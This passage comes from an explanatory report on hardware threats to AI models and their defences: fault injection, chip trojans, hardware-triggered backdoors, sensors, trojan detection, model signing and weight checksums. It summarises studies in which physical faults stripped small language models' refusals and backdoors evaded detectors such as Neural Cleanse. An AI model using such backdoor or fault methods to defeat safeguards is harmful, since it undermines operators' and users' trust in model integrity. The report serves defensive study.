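| Shared FPGA | Wrong results | A circuit on the same chip | Lee and colleagues |
| Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 | Accuracy below 5% until someone reloaded the model | Physical, with the case removed | Kučerák and colleagues |
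| NVIDIA Jetson modules | Small language models complied with harmful requests, and a robot arm made dangerous movements | Physical, with the cooling removed | Horvath and colleagues |

Kučerák and colleagues tested three image-recognition models on the Intel stick by disturbing it at a spot they already knew was sensitive. Between 18% and 31% of attempts caused a lasting collapse in accuracy, yet the stick kept returning answers without an error message. An attacker who didn't know the sensitive spots would succeed far less often. When the researchers tried 2,750 random positions on an idle stick, only three attempts clearly caused a lasting collapse.

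An idle stick with a loaded model was about as vulnerable at the sensitive spot as one running the model. A system that checks the weights only when it loads them would therefore miss this damage.

Hommes and colleagues used a physical fault to trigger a backdoor in an image model, which behaved normally until the fault occurred. The backdoor detectors they tried could miss it because the images contained nothing suspicious. The attack requires access twice, first to plant the backdoor in the model and later to cause the fault. They demonstrated it only on a microcontroller with simple image datasets.

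The Jetson experiments are more worrying because they involved language models and a moving machine. But the language models had only about a billion weights, and Horvath and colleagues describe a narrow margin between removing a model's refusals and crashing the device or making the model produce nonsense. An attacker also gains little if the model is public, since anyone can run an altered copy on their own computer. The attack matters more when a company keeps the model locked inside the device, or when the model controls a machine near people. The researchers notified NVIDIA on 9 October 2026, and NVIDIA acknowledged the report ten days later.

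### What this means for data-centre GPUs

None of these experiments changed a model's answers on a data-centre GPU. However, *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, November 2026) reports using voltage faults to override factory limits on an NVIDIA card with the same chip as the A100. Someone with physical access can therefore defeat such limits on a data-centre-class chip, although Kate aimed to unlock the card's hardware, not to corrupt a model.

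Data-centre GPUs have some advantages over the small devices. Many have their memory in the same package as the processor, which makes it harder to tamper with the connection between them, as Lee and colleagues explain. They also usually have error-correcting memory, which edge accelerators often lack. But Horvath and colleagues warn that an electromagnetic pulse often flips several neighbouring bits at once, which can be too many for SECDED to handle. For now, the main protection is probably that few people can physically reach these GPUs.

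### Sensors on the chip

A chip can include sensors that detect a disturbance and stop the calculation. He et al. built and tested one such sensor, and both they and Lee et al. report results for other sensors.

| Sensor | Extra chip area | Detection in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clock monitor (He and colleagues) | 1,500 square micrometres per monitor | A pair detects all 12 types of clock fault; one monitor detects nine |
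| Encryption circuit (described by Lee and colleagues) | 5.9% | All 3 million clock faults and all 100,000 electromagnetic faults |
| Laser sensors (reviewed by He and colleagues) | 3% to 28%, depending on the design | No rate given |

The clock monitor first measures the normal length of a clock pulse, using an adjustable chain of delays. It then checks every pulse against two limits:

shortest allowed length < pulse length < longest allowed length

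If a pulse falls outside the limits, the monitor raises an alarm within the same clock cycle. It can also detect voltage dips, electromagnetic disturbances and temperature changes, because these alter the monitor's own delays and make the comparison fail even if the clock is normal. Every clock varies slightly, so limits that are too tight cause false alarms, but widening them too far causes the monitor to miss small disturbances.

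The monitor is small enough to put in many places on a chip. A pair in every square millimetre would take up 0.3% of the chip and use at most about 2 milliwatts per square millimetre. That spacing is an illustration, since nobody has shown how many a large GPU would need. The prototype, which uses an old manufacturing process, handles clock speeds up to 1.26 GHz, but an A100 can run at 1.41 GHz, so a GPU version would need a faster design.

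The encryption circuit repeatedly encrypts and decrypts a known value, which should return to its original form after a fixed number of rounds. A fault that disturbs the whole chip will very probably disturb this calculation too. The method missed none of 3 million clock faults, so its true miss rate for faults of that kind is probably below one in a million. That estimate doesn't apply to faults aimed precisely enough to hit the AI circuits but not the encryption circuit, which Lee and colleagues note the method can't detect.

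MITRE's *MID 062*, an entry in a public catalogue of defences for embedded devices, says that a finely aimed electromagnetic fault can get past a single voltage or clock sensor for the whole chip, but that several sensors spread across the chip can detect it. Some microcontrollers have a simpler circuit that resets them when the voltage drops too far. Researchers have got past this circuit too, although it made their attacks harder.

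Some sensors are already in commercial products. Intel introduced one with its 12th-generation Core processors. It detects timing errors caused by disturbances of the voltage, the clock or the electromagnetic environment. But Intel added it to the processor's built-in security and management engine, so it doesn't necessarily detect faults in the circuits that run an AI model.

As with ECC, an attacker can set off the alarm to interrupt the service, so a robot or vehicle also needs a safe way to stop.

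### Enclosures, locked controls and guards

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened the device. This would help against attacks like those on the Intel stick and the Jetson modules, because the researchers had to remove the case or the cooling first. A plain seal works only if someone inspects it, and by then the device may already have given wrong answers. Some enclosures can instead switch the device off as soon as someone opens them. Shielding inside the enclosure can also weaken electromagnetic pulses.

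None of these studies measured how often enclosures stop or reveal an attack. According to the abstract of a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, enclosures have limits when an attacker has unlimited time to study and modify the hardware. An enclosure therefore protects a robot in a busy warehouse, where an attacker has a few minutes, better than it protects a robot that the attacker owns. With enough time, the attacker may also be able to extract secrets from the chip, including the keys the device uses for attestation.

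Locking a chip's power controls protects against software attacks, but not against someone who disturbs the power supply directly. Only trusted firmware should be able to change the voltage and clock speed, and only within a range in which the chip works reliably. The operator loses some freedom to tune the chip for speed or energy use.

On shared FPGAs, the provider can inspect each customer's circuit before loading it. *MaliGNNoma* uses a machine-learning model to recognise malicious circuits, but recommends combining this with other defences. Amazon gives each customer a separate chip, which removes the shared power supply and doesn't depend on recognising every malicious design.

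The operator of a data centre can control who reaches the machines, but access control doesn't help when the attacker owns the device. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for checking how a facility uses its AI hardware, treats access control, guards and inspections as prerequisites and doesn't rely only on tamper-evident seals or signing keys to protect against tampering. Guards can't stop a technician who has permission to enter, but the operator can require a second person to be present and can test the machine after every repair.

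### Repeating calculations and testing known inputs

A device can also compute an answer twice, some time apart, and compare the results. A brief disturbance will usually affect only one run. If an attacker succeeds one time in five and the attempts are independent, the chance of hitting both runs is one in 25. To go unnoticed, both faults would also have to produce the same wrong answer. Random pauses make it even harder to disturb the same step twice. Running everything twice takes about twice the computing, so a device with little power to spare might repeat only its most important decisions.

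Running the model twice and comparing the answers doesn't catch a fault that has changed the stored weights, because both runs use the same damaged model. To catch such a fault, the device has to reload the model from a trusted copy before the second run, or compare its answer with another device's.

Kučerák and colleagues suggest a less demanding check for lasting damage, in which the device regularly classifies a few pictures with known correct outputs. In 12 of the 22 lasting failures they examined in detail, the stick gave every picture the same label. In the other 10, its labels still matched the healthy model's on about 23% of pictures, so a single test picture would miss this kind of failure about 23% of the time. Five pictures would all miss it about 0.06% of the time if the errors are independent. Reloading the model restored its accuracy in every observed case.

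The device may still give wrong answers until the next check. Checking every minute limits this period to about a minute, which may be acceptable for sorting parcels but not for a robot arm next to a person.

Rahaman and colleagues highlight another inexpensive option for edge devices, in which software watches the chip's performance counters for unusual patterns. This may reveal a fault that changes how a program runs, but it is less promising for purely numerical errors, since the counters on ByteDance's defective GPUs looked normal.

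### Fault injection as a test

Engineers also use fault injection to test how a system handles faults before they deploy it. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) describes several methods. In a beam test, researchers expose a chip to radiation and measure the errors in its output. Simulated faults, like those in most of the bit-flip studies, are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they can reproduce only the kinds of fault engineers thought of.

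NVIDIA's management software for data-centre GPUs can also simulate faults, which lets operators test whether their software responds properly when a GPU reports a problem. These simulations don't cover a GPU that computes wrongly and reports nothing, so a full test also has to change some numbers without triggering an error message.

A useful result from such a test is the share of harmful faults that the defences catch:

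coverage = harmful faults detected ÷ all harmful faults

Results from the Intel stick show why engineers should measure the share of harmful faults that each defence catches. When Kučerák and colleagues disturbed the stick while it ran VGG-11, one of the three image models, 40% of the attempts made the device fail, 19% caused a lasting collapse and 16% a small loss of accuracy. A watchdog, which restarts a device that stops responding, would catch only the device failures, or 53% of the harmful faults. Adding test pictures would raise coverage to 79% if they caught every lasting collapse. For the small losses, which are the hardest to detect, the researchers recommend comparing the answers of two or more accelerators.

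Fault injection can also help engineers choose a model. The stick failed in only 19% of attempts when running ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, compared with 40% for VGG-11, but the two ResNets suffered a lasting collapse in 24% and 31% of attempts, respectively. With 256 attempts per model, the difference between 24% and 31% could be chance, but the difference between 19% and 40% almost certainly isn't. VGG-11 may still be the better choice if the device can restart safely, because a failed device is easier to notice than a wrong answer. *AFarePart* uses simulated faults even earlier, to decide how to divide a model among several edge chips so that faults do less damage.

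Such tests don't predict how often faults will occur in service. Kučerák and colleagues caused every disturbance themselves, at a spot chosen for its sensitivity, and they caution against using their figures as a natural error rate. The tests are better suited to checking whether the alarms work and the system recovers. Engineers should repeat them whenever they change the model, the chip or the software.

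## Malicious circuits built into the chip

Researchers have built hardware trojans that change a model's answers, but nobody has publicly confirmed one in a commercial AI accelerator. A chip with a trojan does what someone designed it to do, unlike a defective chip or one that an attacker disturbs from outside.

### Where a trojan could enter

A company that designs an accelerator often buys some circuits as finished blocks from other firms. It uses design software to turn the whole design into a layout, a detailed plan of the transistors and wires, which it sends to a factory. Most design companies don't own a modern factory, as Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026).

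A trojan could enter at any of these steps. A supplier could hide a circuit in a block it sells, or a compromised design program could add one. Someone could also change the layout files at the factory or on the way there. According to Dorschel and colleagues, one person with access to the files may be enough, because the factory then processes the altered layout as usual.

To add a malicious circuit to an ordinary chip after manufacture, an attacker would have to replace the chip with an altered one. FPGAs are easier to change because their circuits come from a configuration file, which an attacker may be able to replace on a device already in use.

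Operators usually check a model for tampering by comparing its file with a trusted copy or scanning the weights for signs of a backdoor. Both checks happen outside the accelerator. If a trojan changes a weight after the chip has received it, the chip calculates with the wrong number even though the file is still correct.

### A stop sign that the chip misreads

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues added a trojan to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, now part of AMD. They loaded the design onto an FPGA and used it to run a model that recognises German traffic signs. The trojan replaced 30 of the model's weights inside the chip. When a picture of a stop sign contained the trigger, the system classified it as a right-of-way sign 78% of the time.

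The altered system was right on about 94% of ordinary pictures, compared with 97.4% for the original model. Most of that drop comes from compressing the model to the eight-bit weights the accelerator needs, which lowers accuracy to 94.5% even without a trojan, so an operator might not notice the trojan's effect. The extra circuitry took up less than 1% of the design and didn't slow it down.

The attack requires access at two times. Someone first has to get the trojan into the chip's design, probably before the model exists. Later, someone has to copy the model from a device in use and load the replacement weights into the chip, for example while a car is in a workshop. Until then the trojan does nothing. Warnecke and colleagues think governments and large corporations could carry out the attack. They also argue that it would work on chips with a similar architecture, such as Google's TPU,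 but they didn't test one.

They suggest that software could shuffle the weights before sending them to the accelerator, so that this trojan couldn't find the ones it is meant to replace. The trojan would still be in the chip without the operator knowing.

### A backdoor split between model and chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) split a backdoor between an image model and the chip that runs it, so that neither half does harm alone. The model gave the attacker's chosen label to 93% to 100% of pictures with the trigger when the chip's half was active, and to at most 0.6% without the altered chip. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than three percentage points.

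Two programs that scan models for backdoors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, flagged none of the altered models. This is expected, since the model on its own answers correctly. After further training, the attack still worked about 90% of the time or more. Amgain and colleagues also tried two tests that use only a system's inputs and outputs. Even with the chip's half of the backdoor active, these tests were little better than guessing at telling pictures with the trigger from ordinary ones.

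This attack changes the model's weights, so comparing them with a trusted original would reveal it. But the customer may have downloaded the altered model and have no clean original. Even a customer who trained the model may be unable to read the weights back from the finished device. A contractor who prepares a customer's model for a custom chip could alter both the model and the chip.

The evidence is weaker for the chip's half than for the model's. The researchers designed the circuit in enough detail to estimate its size and power use, but they didn't manufacture a chip. They studied custom chips for small devices, not GPUs.

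### Backdoors that need no malicious chip

An attacker can also use the small rounding differences between healthy GPUs to hide a backdoor in a model. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of these differences. Adding up ten thousand products of 0.01 × 0.01 should give exactly 1, but an NVIDIA A100 gave about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

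Such a small difference rarely changes an answer unless the model scores two labels almost equally. The researchers altered image models to do this for one chosen picture, so the rounding determined which label the model gave. They changed only the models, not the GPUs.

The attack worked in more than 94% of attempts for nearly all pairs of the five NVIDIA GPU set-ups the researchers tested, and the models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. With one type of model, the attack failed on the pair consisting of an ordinary A100 and an A100 divided into virtual GPUs, because both produced exactly the same numbers. The attack also became unreliable when the researchers chose several pictures at once, and it no longer worked with five.

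A company could run into this problem if it tests a downloaded model on cheap GPUs and then serves it on expensive ones. If investigators later run the suspicious picture on the cheap GPUs, they get the correct label. Testing on the same type of GPU that will serve the model would reveal the wrong label only if the test happens to include the chosen picture.

Further training works much better here than against *HAMLOCK*. After a single training step on clean data, the backdoor survived in 0% to 6% of cases, depending on the type of model. Running the model in a mix of number formats left 10% to 25% of the backdoors working. Processing several pictures together disabled the backdoor on some combinations of model and GPU but had almost no effect on others. Möller and colleagues therefore recommend changing the model before use instead of relying on differences in how it runs. They tested only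 image models, so it is unclear how well the attack or the defence would work with language models.

These results also matter to anyone looking for trojans in the chip itself. If two types of GPU give different answers, both chips may be fine, because the cause may be a manipulated model or harmless rounding.

### Proving that a design is clean

Methods for finding trojans apply at different stages of a chip's life, so a method that works well at one stage may be useless against a trojan added later.

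| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The design's source code | Circuits that someone adds after the check |
| Functional tests | A finished chip and the correct results | Trojans that the test inputs don't trigger |
| Power and timing measurements | A clean chip for comparison | Very small trojans |
| Imaging | The layout files, an electron microscope and chips to destroy | Trojans already in the layout, and changes that look like the original |

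Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check every possible case, whereas a test can try only some. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents a version that doesn't need a clean design for comparison. It applies to circuits whose result depends only on the current input, such as one that encrypts a message with a given key.

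The method compares two copies of the same design. Both copies get the same input, but the proof program may assume any earlier history for each of them. It then tries to prove this statement:

same inputs at step t ⇒ same stored values and outputs at steps t+1, t+2, …

Suppose the design contains a trojan that activates after a certain series of messages. In one of the possible histories, the trojan is active in one copy and inactive in the other. The copies then behave differently, the proof fails, and the program shows the engineer where the difference appeared. The engineer doesn't need to guess what triggers the trojan or what it does. A separate check looks for parts of the circuit that the inputs never reach, since a trojan could run there on its own timer.

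The method found all 28 trojans in a public collection of encryption circuits, 27 through the proof and one through the separate check. Each proof step took one to three seconds on an ordinary desktop processor. The method also confirmed that the versions without trojans were clean, though it raised two false alarms in the process. The researchers left out three simpler trojans that react only to the current input and that other methods can find.

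This proof method would be harder to apply to an AI chip. An accelerator keeps weights and settings in its memory between calculations, so its results are supposed to depend on what it received earlier. Engineers would have to tell the proof program which of these dependencies are legitimate, and they could approve a malicious one by mistake. A GPU would be harder still because it is a programmable processor, a type of circuit that Duque Antón and colleagues leave for future work.

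AI can speed up the review of larger designs. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses language models to locate suspicious lines in a chip's design code, and its researchers assembled more than 17,000 designs to do this. But Duque Antón and colleagues point out that machine learning can't guarantee that a design is free of malicious circuits. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), Hasan, Hasan and colleagues want simulation and formal proof to back up a language model's findings.

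AI tools used to review an accelerator design that NVIDIA has published found that one block doesn't check where its requests come from, and a simulation confirmed this. This was a possible weakness, not a trojan, and whether it matters depends on the rest of the chip. The review also depends on having the design, which a customer who buys a finished data-centre GPU doesn't normally get. The designer can review it, but that gives little assurance if the designer is the attacker.

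### Testing and measuring finished chips

Factories test every chip, but mainly to find manufacturing defects. If a trojan reacts to one input in a trillion, a billion random tests have about a 0.1% chance of triggering it. Such tests would not detect the trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built, because it can't change any answers until someone loads the replacement weights.

Testing is more useful once the chip is running the actual model. The operator can run the same inputs through a software version of the compressed model and compare the answers, or compare chips from different makers. Warnecke and colleagues consider this the way to notice their trojan's effects, although it wouldn't identify the trigger. The comparison can reveal the trojan only if some inputs contain the trigger, so checking live requests is better than repeating a fixed set of test pictures.

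A trojan also uses a little power and may delay some signals. Engineers can measure both on a suspicious chip and compare the results with those from a clean one. But if the trojan was already in the design, every chip of that type contains it, so there is no clean chip to compare against.

Normal differences between chips also hide small trojans. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the usual detection limit at trojans a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the chip's own design. On a chip with 50 billion transistors, the lower end of that range is five million transistors, so an attacker could hide a substantial circuit in a large AI chip.

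*HAMLOCK*'s circuit would be easier to find in some chips than in others. It added at most 0.1% to the area of any of the three accelerators in the study, and less than 0.004% to that of the largest, but it could raise the smallest one's power use by 3.4%. Amgain and colleagues argue that normal variation would hide the circuit, but they took no measurements on hardware, so their description of it as undetectable is a prediction.

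According to the 2015 paper, someone who alters a chip at the factory can also alter any sensors the designer built into it to detect trojans. This is the root-of-trust problem again, since the sensors come from the same factory as the circuits they are supposed to check.

### Comparing chips with their plans

Imaging can find changes that someone made to a chip's circuits after the layout was finished. Engineers grind or etch away the chip's layers, photograph the circuits with an electron microscope and use software to compare the pictures with the layout.

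Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this on four real chips. They couldn't add trojans to existing chips, so they made 40 small changes to the plans and searched for places where the chips and plans differed. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that they found 37. There were about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits designers use to build a chip. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometre process, where a speck of dust could hide a row of cells.

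Three years later, Dorschel and colleagues analysed the same pictures with a better method and missed none of the changes. But they also found that the cell collections for all four chips contained cells with different functions that looked practically the same in the pictures, a problem that better software can't solve. An attacker who knows this could swap such cells. The 2023 team hadn't chosen its changes to be hard to see, so finding all of them is weak evidence that the method would catch a well-informed attacker.

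Look-alike cells were more common on the chips with smaller features. This is worrying for AI accelerators, since even the A100 from 2020 uses a 7-nanometre process, although we can't simply extrapolate from four older chips. Designers, but not buyers of finished GPUs, can protect future chips by identifying the look-alikes in advance and not using them. This takes up very little extra space and barely slows the chip.

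An attacker could also change the chemical make-up of the transistors without changing their shape. Special microscope techniques can reveal some of these changes, but they cost much more. The 2015 paper cites an estimate that good pictures of the layer just above the transistors cost 16 times as much as pictures of a wiring layer.

Because imaging destroys the chip, a buyer can examine only samples. If a share p of the chips contains a trojan and the buyer examines n of them, then

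chance of examining at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If someone changed the layout files, every chip made from them is altered, so imaging one sample is enough to find the change. If someone slipped altered chips into a delivery and they make up 1% of it, ten samples have less than a 10% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the buyer would have to destroy about 300 chips. Imaging is therefore a reasonable way to check a factory, but a poor way to check whether individual chips were altered or replaced afterwards.

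### Hardened layouts and trusted suppliers

Designers can also try to leave an attacker as little room as possible. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, improved layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the experts could exploit. Hardening can make an attack more difficult, but this result is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

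Warnecke and colleagues conclude that security-critical AI needs a factory its users can trust. A trusted factory doesn't help if the trojan is already in a circuit block the designer bought, so the designer also has to control access to the design files, vet employees and suppliers, and check the design software. An open design would let outsiders look for trojans, but the factory could still build a chip that differs from it.

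All this is expensive, and only large buyers can demand it. Most companies have to choose among the few makers of powerful AI chips and trust what the maker tells them. A device identity check can help them confirm that a chip comes from the maker they chose, but not that its design is free of malicious circuits.

### No confirmed case in an AI chip on sale

The demonstrations show that trojans can change a model's answers, but not that anyone has used them in a real attack. Even Amgain and colleagues, who consider the threat urgent, acknowledge a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" involving AI accelerators, but they cite reports of backdoors in other hardware, including a military-grade FPGA.

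The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no such trojans exist, because few people have the equipment and design files to look for them. Still, operators have found many GPUs with accidental defects, including the 23 at ByteDance, and the attacks on AI chips require extensive preparation, while accidental defects occur without any. An operator with a limited budget should probably deal with faulty GPUs first. Governments and armed forces have more reason to worry about trojans, because their opponents may have the money and patience for such an attack.

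### China's questions about the H20

The best-known public accusation concerns NVIDIA's H20, a GPU the company designed for China to comply with US export rules. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" and to hand over documents (Fortune, 2025). The United States had lifted a ban on selling the chip to China a few weeks earlier.

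The regulator's notice, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, gives two main reasons for the regulator's concern. American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed US experts had said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025) also mentions the lawmakers' proposal as a cause.

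NVIDIA denied the accusation the same day, saying its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of ‘Kill Switches’ in AI Chips* (Sun, 2025) reports that the company repeated the denial the following week. CPO Magazine describes a post in which NVIDIA said its chips do not and should not have kill switches, and cited as a warning the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government.

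The regulator's stated reasons concern what American chips might be able or required to do, and they don't include a test that found a backdoor in an H20. NVIDIA sells the chip, and customers can't easily verify its denial. The accusation concerned location tracking and remote shutdown, not wrong answers from AI models. If a maker added such a function itself, the function would be part of the official layout, so comparing the chip with its plans would show no difference.

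## Checking that the weights have not changed

A model's operator can know exactly what every weight should be. A program can therefore calculate a short value called a checksum from the weights while they are still correct, calculate it again later, and compare the two.

The developer signs the model file at release, and the operator verifies the signature when loading the file. The server then stores checksums for groups of weights and, while the model runs, checks the weights in GPU memory against them at intervals. If a checksum doesn't match, the server reloads the weights from a clean copy.

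### Signing the model file

Looking at a model's weights doesn't show whether someone has altered them. Google (2025) gives this as a reason to sign models, since an attacker can tamper with them at any point between training and use.

To sign a model, the developer's software first calculates a cryptographic hash of every file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. Changing one bit of the file changes about half of the hash's bits, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The software then signs the list of hashes with the developer's private key.

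*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a shared format for such signatures. NVIDIA, which uses the format for its own catalogue of models, explains that one signature covers the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Checking the signature therefore also reveals whether an attacker has swapped one of the other files.

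Before loading the model, the operator's software recalculates the hashes and checks who signed them. Checking the signer matters because an attacker can sign an altered model with a different key. IBM therefore tells users of its Granite models which identity to expect. Signatures made through Sigstore also go into a public log that nobody can edit afterwards, according to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*. Developers who watch the log can spot a signature that someone else made in their name.

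A valid signature shows that the file is the one the developer released. It doesn't show that the model is good, since a developer can sign a model with a backdoor in it. It also doesn't show whether the copy in GPU memory has changed since the file was checked.

### Plain, keyed and cryptographic checksums

The server should calculate its reference checksums from the verified file, because otherwise a bit flip during loading would become part of the reference. If the server compresses the weights while loading them, it has to calculate the checksums from a trusted compressed copy.

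The simplest checksum is the sum of a group of weights. Suppose the group contains the eight-bit weights 12, −7, 30 and 5, which add up to 40. If an accident flips the top bit of the 5, that weight becomes −123 and the sum drops to −88, so the check catches the error. If the top bit of the −7 flips as well, that weight becomes 121 and the sum is 40 again. Accidental flips rarely cancel out like this, but an attacker could look for flips that do.

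A keyed checksum makes such flips hard to choose. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, use a secret key to decide whether to add or subtract each weight. If the key says to subtract the second weight and add the others, the sum is 54 before the two flips and −202 after them. RADAR doesn't store the whole sum M, only two bits of it:

S_A = ⌊M ÷ 256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M ÷ 128⌋ mod 2

Both bits are 0 for a sum of 54, but S_A is 1 for −202, which reveals the change. Even with a random key, this pair of flips would cancel out half the time. RADAR further lowers the attacker's chances by grouping weights that are far apart in memory, at a secret spacing.

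Two bits are enough to catch most flips but give limited protection against an attacker who can try many times. A cryptographic hash is much stronger. But if it has no key, anyone can calculate it, so an attacker who can overwrite the stored reference can replace it with the hash of the altered weights. With a keyed hash, the attacker also needs the key.

The stored checksums also need protection. *DeepNcode* (2024) points out that one extra fault in its stored checksum could defeat RADAR. Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't reach the checksums, because they fit in 5.6 KB of on-chip memory for the image model ResNet-18. At the same rate of two bits per 512 weights, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 34 MB, which is much harder to keep on the chip.

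Guo, Liu and colleagues argue in *ModelShield* that even an unkeyed hash is safe from Rowhammer. To forge one, an attacker would have to flip some of its bits from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0, but the cells in one row of memory flip in only one direction. This argument is good as long as the attacker can only flip bits, but an attacker who has taken over the host, as in GPUThor, can rewrite the references or turn the check off. The references and the key are therefore safer on a separate device.

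### What it costs to keep checking

Suppose a GPU holds 70 GB of weights, which is the size of Llama 3 70B at one byte per weight, and can read 3.35 TB per second. A full pass then takes at least

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.021 seconds

If the server checks the weights once a minute, the checks take 0.021 seconds out of every 60, or about 0.035% of the GPU's time. A flip can happen at any point between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for 30 seconds on average and a minute at most.

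| Time between checks | Minimum share of GPU time | Average delay before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.035% | 30 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 0.21% | 5 seconds |
| 1 second | 2.1% | 0.5 seconds |

These are minimums because they count only the reading. Calculating the checksum can take much longer. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports tests of a RADAR-style checksum on an NVIDIA H200, using a Mistral model whose protected weights take up about 11 GB. Each pass added roughly 73 milliseconds, more than 20 times what reading alone would take at 3.35 TB per second. At the measured checksum speed, checking 70 GB would take nearly half a second, or about 0.8% of the time if done once a minute. That is still a small overhead, and better software could probably reduce it.

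The 73-millisecond check added only 5% to the time for processing a long prompt, but running it before every token added 131% to the time for generating each token.

The choice of hash also matters. On a GPU, ModelShield's check with SHA-256 added between 168% and 781% to the running time of three small image models. The calculation is slow because each step needs the result of the previous one, so the GPU's many processing units can't share the work. Guo and colleagues therefore split each layer into chunks, hashed the chunks at the same time and then hashed the results. If a layer has n blocks of data and c chunks, the number of steps one after another is

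(n ÷ c − 1) + (c − 1)

The number of steps is smallest when the number of chunks, c, is the square root of the number of blocks, n. For 10,000 blocks, using 100 chunks reduces the steps from 9,999 to 198. Chunking combined with xxHash, a fast non-cryptographic hash, brought the overhead below 2%. The paper doesn't report how fast SHA-256 would be with chunking.

ModelShield runs its check after the model has calculated an answer but before the user gets it. If the weights are correct at that point, they were almost certainly correct during the calculation too, because Rowhammer can't easily flip a bit back. This timing removes the 30-second gap. But a chatbot that shows its answer word by word would have to hold the text back until the check finished.

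### From image models to language models

In tests on ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 bit flips chosen by an attack method, and added less than 2% to the running time on a simulated processor. It mainly protects the top bit of each weight, where flips do the most damage. A third check bit per group of weights extends the protection to the second-highest bit.

*NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) saves time by checking only a few weights. It makes some neurons more sensitive so that an attacker's search will pick the weights attached to them. These decoy weights made up about 0.5% of the weights in the image model ResNet-34, and checking and repairing them added 0.69 milliseconds to a 14-millisecond calculation. An attacker who knows where the decoys are can avoid them completely. The method also does little against accidents, since a random flip would miss the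 decoys about 99.5% of the time.

Checking the weights isn't enough if an attacker can change the program that uses them. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied image models that a compiler had turned into standalone programs. Flipping a single bit in the program code could reduce the model to guessing, and on average 2.9% of the bits had this effect. The code that compares checksums is just as exposed, and a single flip there can make the program skip the comparison.

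BitShield calculates a checksum of the code and uses it as a key for a second check, which looks for unusual patterns in how the model reaches its decisions. Disabling the checksum garbles the second check, which then raises an alarm. The method stopped 97.5% of simulated attack attempts, including all those on the code, and increased running time by an average of 2.5%. The experiments ran on a CPU, so they don't show how well it would protect GPU code, such as the maths library that GPUBreach altered.

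*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for language models in which the server runs a fixed test text of about 200 tokens through the model and compares the last layer's output with a stored result. Almost any changed weight changes that output slightly. The method detected more than 94% of single bit flips and nearly all multiple flips, and added about 1% to 7.7% to the running time. Because the test uses the GPU's normal calculations, it can also reveal some faults in the cache and the arithmetic units. The comparison is exact, so the server has to run the test the same way each time to avoid false alarms from rounding differences.

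Tahmasivand and colleagues say that longer gaps between tests are acceptable because Rowhammer is slow, and cite an experiment in which one useful flip took about 30 hours per memory bank. GPUThor has since produced flips thousands of times faster, so this is no longer a good reason to test rarely.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) combines checking with repair. It stores error-correcting bits in the least important bits of a model's less sensitive layers, which takes no extra memory, and scatters them using a secret key. Ten language models with up to 13 billion weights stayed within about one percentage point of their normal accuracy with up to 12% of the bits wrong. By comparison, GPUThor flipped at most about 0.004% of the bits. However, the tests assumed that errors would hit only the protected layers, not the ones that store the error-correcting bits. There is also only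 enough space for those bits to protect at most about 48% of a model.

*SANAI* also includes a design for a circuit that checks each weight on its way to the arithmetic units. The chip has to fetch the weights for every token anyway, so the check needs no extra reads and causes no delay. The circuit would add 0.41% to the area of the small accelerator in the study, but existing GPUs can't get it through an update.

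| Scheme | What it checks | Detection in tests | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | All weights, mainly their top bits | 9.6 of 10 chosen flips | Under 2% |
| NeuroPots | Decoy weights | Nearly all attacks, unless the attacker knows the decoys | About 5% on ResNet-34 |
| BitShield | Program code and the model's decisions | 97.5% of attack attempts stopped | 2.5% |
| LM-Fix | The output for a fixed text | Over 94% of single flips | About 1% to 7.7% |
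| SANAI's circuit | Weights on their way to the arithmetic units | All single flips | None |

The detection rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and kinds of bit flips. For an operator who runs a language model on ordinary GPUs, it is probably most practical to compute a keyed hash of the weights once a minute and occasionally run test texts.

### Going back to a clean copy

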